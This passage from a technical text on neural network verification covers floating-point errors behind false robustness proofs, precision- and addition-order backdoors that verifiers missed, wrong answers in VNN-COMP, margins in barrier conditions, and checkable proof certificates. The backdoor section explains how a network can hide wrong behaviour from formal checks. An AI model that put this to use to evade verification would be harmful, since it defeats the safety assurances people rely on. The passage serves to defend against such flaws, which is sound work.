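Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can produce false guarantees in practice. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier for image classifiers that uses mixed-integer programming. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the label. Then they took the allowed change that came closest to altering the label and repeatedly added random noise of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the same network, and in 82 of the 320 cases the label changed, even though MIPVerify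 had ruled this out.

CROWN's bounds were too loose to prove anything about the darkened digit images, so it produced no false guarantees for them. But Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's guarantee failed under all five ways of computing it. In this network, one neuron's maximum value is exactly zero and a score of 10⁻⁷ decides the label, so a tiny rounding error can change the label.

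The same situation can arise without anyone attacking the learned certificate, because counterexample-guided training can leave the condition satisfied or violated by a very small margin.

A correct proof about a network in exact arithmetic may also fail to hold for the network as a computer runs it. To demonstrate this, Szász and colleagues planted a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in a classifier of handwritten digits. The neuron outputs 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and this difference switches the network to wrong labels. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11 percent in one precision and 0.11 percent in the other. All ten verifier set-ups tested, including beta-CROWN in both precisions, missed a backdoor of this kind.

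Other backdoors depended on the order of additions. With one, the network's accuracy was 0.11 percent when a GPU processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten. All the verifiers detected this backdoor, but they all missed a version that only a few unusual orders would trigger. Directed rounding isn't enough by itself, because a sum in a different order can fall outside the computed range. The verifier would have to account for the precision and order of additions in the deployed computation.

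For a safety certificate, the risk depends on whether the deployed system evaluates h. If the controller is fixed, the system runs only the controller, and h is used only in the proof. Rounding errors in the controller then slightly disturb the control, but a condition with some margin can still hold. A safety filter evaluates h and its gradient at every control step, so rounding errors in either can affect which control it chooses.

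### Wrong answers in VNN-COMP

The annual verification competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The table shows how many wrong answers each tool gave in the main track, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In 2025 the organisers scored the tools twice, once accepting only exact counterexamples and once also accepting those that missed by up to 10⁻⁶. A dash means the tool did not take part.

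| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Act | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

The counts include both false proofs and claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version of a tool by a single developer, got no credit for any counterexample. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the scoring program also penalised NeuralSAT and CORA that year because their output differed slightly from the expected format.

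The counts can also miss false proofs, because a false proof is usually detected only when another tool finds a counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave one wrong answer and 3,164 correct ones in 2026, which is good evidence of reliability but not a measured error rate. Alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck each solved all 12 instances from the safety certificate benchmark of Yang and colleagues. On the same instances, nnenum gave one wrong answer and Agate gave six.

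In 2025, accepting near misses within a tolerance as counterexamples changed 382 of SobolBox's proofs from correct to wrong. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the loosened one. Since 2026, only a counterexample that violates the exact property counts against another tool's proof. The organisers still check counterexamples in floating point, and in 2025 they found some that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another.

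### Tolerances and margins

A tolerance in the query itself makes a condition easier to prove, but the proof then establishes less. One discrete-time example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues has the verifier prove

V(x⁺) − V(x) + 0.1 V(x) < 10⁻⁶,

where x⁺ is the next state. With zero on the right, the query would fail at the equilibrium, where the left side is exactly zero. The weaker condition gives V(x⁺) < 0.9 V(x) + 10⁻⁶. It therefore guarantees that V falls only where V is at least 10⁻⁵. Trajectories that stay in the domain approach the set V ≤ 10⁻⁵, but the proof doesn't show that they converge to the equilibrium.

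Suppose the verifier proves only that a barrier function h satisfies ∇h · f + αh ≥ −ε. Then h + ε/α satisfies the original barrier condition, so a trajectory that starts in the safe set may leave it, but h stays at or above −ε/α. This guarantee holds only if the proof also covers the states outside the safe set where −ε/α ≤ h < 0.

Whether 10⁻⁶ is small depends on the scale of h. In the running example, the function −10⁻⁷ h falls everywhere on the square where both coordinates are between 0.5 and 1.5, at a rate of at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. A query that accepts any derivative above −10⁻⁶ would still succeed for this function.

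The remedy is to prove that ∇h · f + αh ≥ m for some positive margin m. If the tolerance and the rounding error together are no larger than m, the exact condition follows. In the running example, the three boxes that completed the proof also pass with m = 0.05, so this margin requires no extra splitting. Other certificates may need many more boxes, and an exact value function usually has no positive margin.

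Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing, because the rounding error may be larger. A rigorous margin therefore needs a proven limit on the error of the whole calculation. Directed rounding needs no such limit, because its bounds are already sound. Double precision, which alpha-beta-CROWN supports, reduces the rounding error of each operation by a factor of about 500 million. This makes a false proof much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

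The tolerance δ in dReal loosens the search for violations, so a larger δ can cause more false alarms but never weakens a proof. Alpha-beta-CROWN has an interface that copies dReal's commands, including the δ argument, so anyone who switches to it should check that δ has the same meaning there.

### Proofs that another program can check

Margins don't protect against mistakes in the verifier's formulas or code. For instance, the incorrect tangent bound for tanh in the appendix of Vertovec and colleagues' paper can be off by almost 2, which is far more than any reasonable margin.

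Proving a mature verifier's code correct is close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), because the verifier is a large and complex library. It is more practical for the verifier to output a proof certificate, a record of its proof steps that a much simpler program can check, so that users have to trust only the checker.

For ReLU networks, the certificate can be a list of non-negative multipliers for linear inequalities. Suppose one case of the proof requires both z − 2 ≥ 0 and 1 − z ≥ 0. Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives −1 ≥ 0, so the case is impossible. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as fractions, so the checker makes no rounding errors.

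The verifier Marabou can produce proofs for several piecewise linear activations, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Its original proof checker was part of Marabou, but researchers have since written a separate one and proved it correct. In *PICID* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues combine Marabou with another solver and write the proofs in a standard format for an independent checker. They note that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs. Proof size is one obstacle, because a verifier may record many intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to remove them.

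Gradient bounds for smooth networks are harder to certify. The values of tanh and sine are generally not fractions, so the checker needs guaranteed ranges for them. It must also confirm that the gradient nodes compute the true gradient. TorchLean, a framework by George and colleagues, comes closest to doing this. It uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It includes a proof that its backward pass computes the correct derivative for supported networks, though the proof doesn't cover the GPU routines. TorchLean can also check CROWN-style bounds from an outside verifier, and its examples include derivative bounds for physics-informed networks and safety conditions from control.

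Checking a derivative condition over a whole domain also requires a list of the final boxes and confirmation that they cover the domain. For the hardest benchmark of Vertovec and colleagues, the list would contain about 1.5 million boxes with eight limits each, or roughly 100 megabytes. The checker could recompute the bounds by fixed rules with directed rounding, without searching for splits or counterexamples. If each box took a thousand times as long as in the original GPU run, one processor would need about 12 days. Since the boxes can be checked independently, a hundred processors could finish in about three hours.
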